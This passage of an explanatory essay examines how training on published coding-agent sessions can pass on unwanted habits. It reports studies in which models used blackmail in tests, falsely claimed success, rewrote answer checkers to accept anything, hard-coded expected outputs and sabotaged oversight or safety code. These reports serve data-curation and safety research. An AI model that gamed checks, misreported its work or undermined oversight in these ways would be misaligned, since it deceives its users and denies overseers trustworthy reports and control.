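The experiments apply more directly to sessions from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Suppose a programmer uses a version of Qwen edited to remove its refusals for ordinary coding, then publishes the sessions. If someone else trains the standard Qwen on them, the two models share a starting point, and König and colleagues' results suggest that the standard model could lose some of its caution. Nobody appears to have tested this with published sessions. Trainers could reduce the risk by leaving out sessions from modified versions of their own base model, but they would have to trust the model name in each file, which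 contributors can edit.

Different base models do not guarantee safety either. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* studied habits that nobody had deliberately introduced. Gemini models tended to doubt that the year was 2026, and they often used blackmail in a contrived test. The researchers trained an early version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it showed both habits. The habits were largely absent when the answers to the same prompts came from other companies' models.

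Conmy (2026), in *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, found similar effects between different companies' models. Training NVIDIA's Nemotron on a Gemma model's answers to 20,000 general prompts raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 26%. A Llama model trained on Qwen's answers denied about 35% of well-documented facts that the Chinese government disputes, compared with 1% before training, even though a filter had found only four answers about China to remove. But Gemma's blackmail habit did not pass to a Qwen base model.

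Google DeepMind considers its results evidence against subliminal learning, because the two Gemini models started from different weights. The students may instead have learned from mild traces of the habit that the filters missed, or adopted a general character that includes it. These findings are more relevant than the owl experiment to a volunteer training on Claude sessions, because they involve ordinary answers and habits that nobody planted. But they come from general prompts, and coding sessions may convey less of a model's character.

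Even so, coding data can bring out habits unrelated to code. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee trained an OLMo model only on coding problems, and it began to give politically liberal answers and present both sides of an issue. They suspect that the model had learned these habits in earlier training and that the coding examples merely prompted it to act like an assistant. The model did not become more likely to refuse requests, so coding sessions may be a poor way to teach caution.

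Careful habits might also pass from teacher to student. On tasks that called for deletion, the reversible-action teacher's student chose a reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1% for the original Llama. Dang and colleagues had not filtered out the reversible actions, so the student may simply have imitated them. The result is still encouraging for people who want a student to learn the caution of the agent in the invented session, which asked before deleting a table.

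### Shortcuts that anyone can see

Real sessions also contain visible bad habits. The agent in the invented session, for example, could have deleted a failing test of the sign-up page and said that everything worked. A student model trained on that session would learn to make the same claim.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by falsely claiming success. In 38.33%, it had broken an explicit instruction. These are shares of the problems developers noticed, not of all sessions, so they would miss false reports that developers believed.

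Even rare shortcuts can matter later. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's o4-mini arithmetic puzzles, with access to the answer file and the program that checked the answer. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it occasionally rewrote the checker to accept anything, though nobody had asked it to cheat. As developers commonly do, the researchers kept the attempts that passed the check. Of these roughly 15,600 attempts, 1.2% were cheats.

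Students trained on these attempts hardly cheated at first. Khalifa and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the students whenever the check passed. After this, one Qwen model cheated on 96% of the puzzles, almost always by disabling the checker. Without the earlier training on o4-mini's attempts, only two of eight models learned to cheat under the same rewards. One Llama model did not learn to cheat even with that training.

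The habit also spread to ordinary programming problems. In the same Qwen model, the share of solutions passing the visible tests that relied on cheating, such as hard-coding the expected answers, rose from 3% to 38%. A lab that fine-tunes a model on donated sessions might therefore see no problem in testing until the lab, or someone who downloads the model, adds reinforcement learning.

Selecting sessions by whether the tests passed removes honest failures but keeps sessions in which the agent passed by cheating. A better check would compare the test files before and after the session, although developers sometimes have good reasons to change a test.

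### Whether cheating leads to worse behaviour

Some researchers worry that a model trained to take shortcuts will become dishonest or hostile in unrelated situations, a result known as emergent misalignment. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor et al., 2025) trained models on examples of cheating at harmless tasks and reported that this could lead to other misaligned behaviour, but later results are mixed.

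In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 605 of those examples mixed with ordinary chats. The model's score on a 100-point cheating scale rose from 20.9 to 63.5, but at most 1.4% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Taylor and colleagues had also found only a weak effect in Qwen models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, but they did deceive people and sabotage oversight more often.

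Other experiments found wider effects. Khalifa and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks then cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that models became more misaligned after learning to cheat on coding problems with faulty tests. This happened even when they had first been trained on about 56,000 documents that described such cheating as compatible with good behaviour.

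Models in the last two studies learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, which might explain why the effects were stronger than in Epifano's experiment. Someone who only fine-tunes on published sessions will more likely get a model that cheats at coding, which is still a problem in an agent with access to real files.

### Rewriting bad examples

Deleting a bad example doesn't show the student model what to do instead. Epifano deleted a quarter of the cheating examples from the training data, and the model cheated as much as before. Replacing the same examples with honest attempts lowered its cheating score by 21 points. In a similar experiment with bad medical advice, 28.5% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned. Deleting a quarter of the bad advice reduced that rate to 26.8%, while correcting the same quarter reduced it to 19.5%.

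Conmy's results were similar. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts from Gemma's data left Nemotron's blackmail rate at 26%, but replacing Gemma's answers to those prompts with another model's reduced the rate to 8.7%. Google DeepMind found the same pattern with Gemini.

Deletion did work for Khalifa and colleagues, who removed every cheating attempt before training. The Qwen model then learned to solve the puzzles honestly under the same rewards. The researchers could identify every cheat because the arithmetic had an exact answer. Epifano, by contrast, left three quarters of the bad examples in place. People cleaning real sessions will rarely have an exact test, so they are likely to miss some bad examples.

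Developers' objections could help trainers find examples worth correcting. Baumann and colleagues report that users in SWE-chat push back in half of all turns, by correcting the agent, reporting a failure or interrupting it. A trainer could look at what the agent did just before each objection and replace any false report by the agent with an accurate one. The edited session would no longer be a faithful record, so researchers studying agent behavior would still need the original.

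Trainers have to test the finished model to find habits that leave no visible trace. Dang and colleagues recommend giving both the teacher and student models ambiguous tasks in which a destructive action is possible but unnecessary. Volunteers usually can't test the exact model behind someone else's session, but they can add such tasks to the before-and-after tests they run for refusals.
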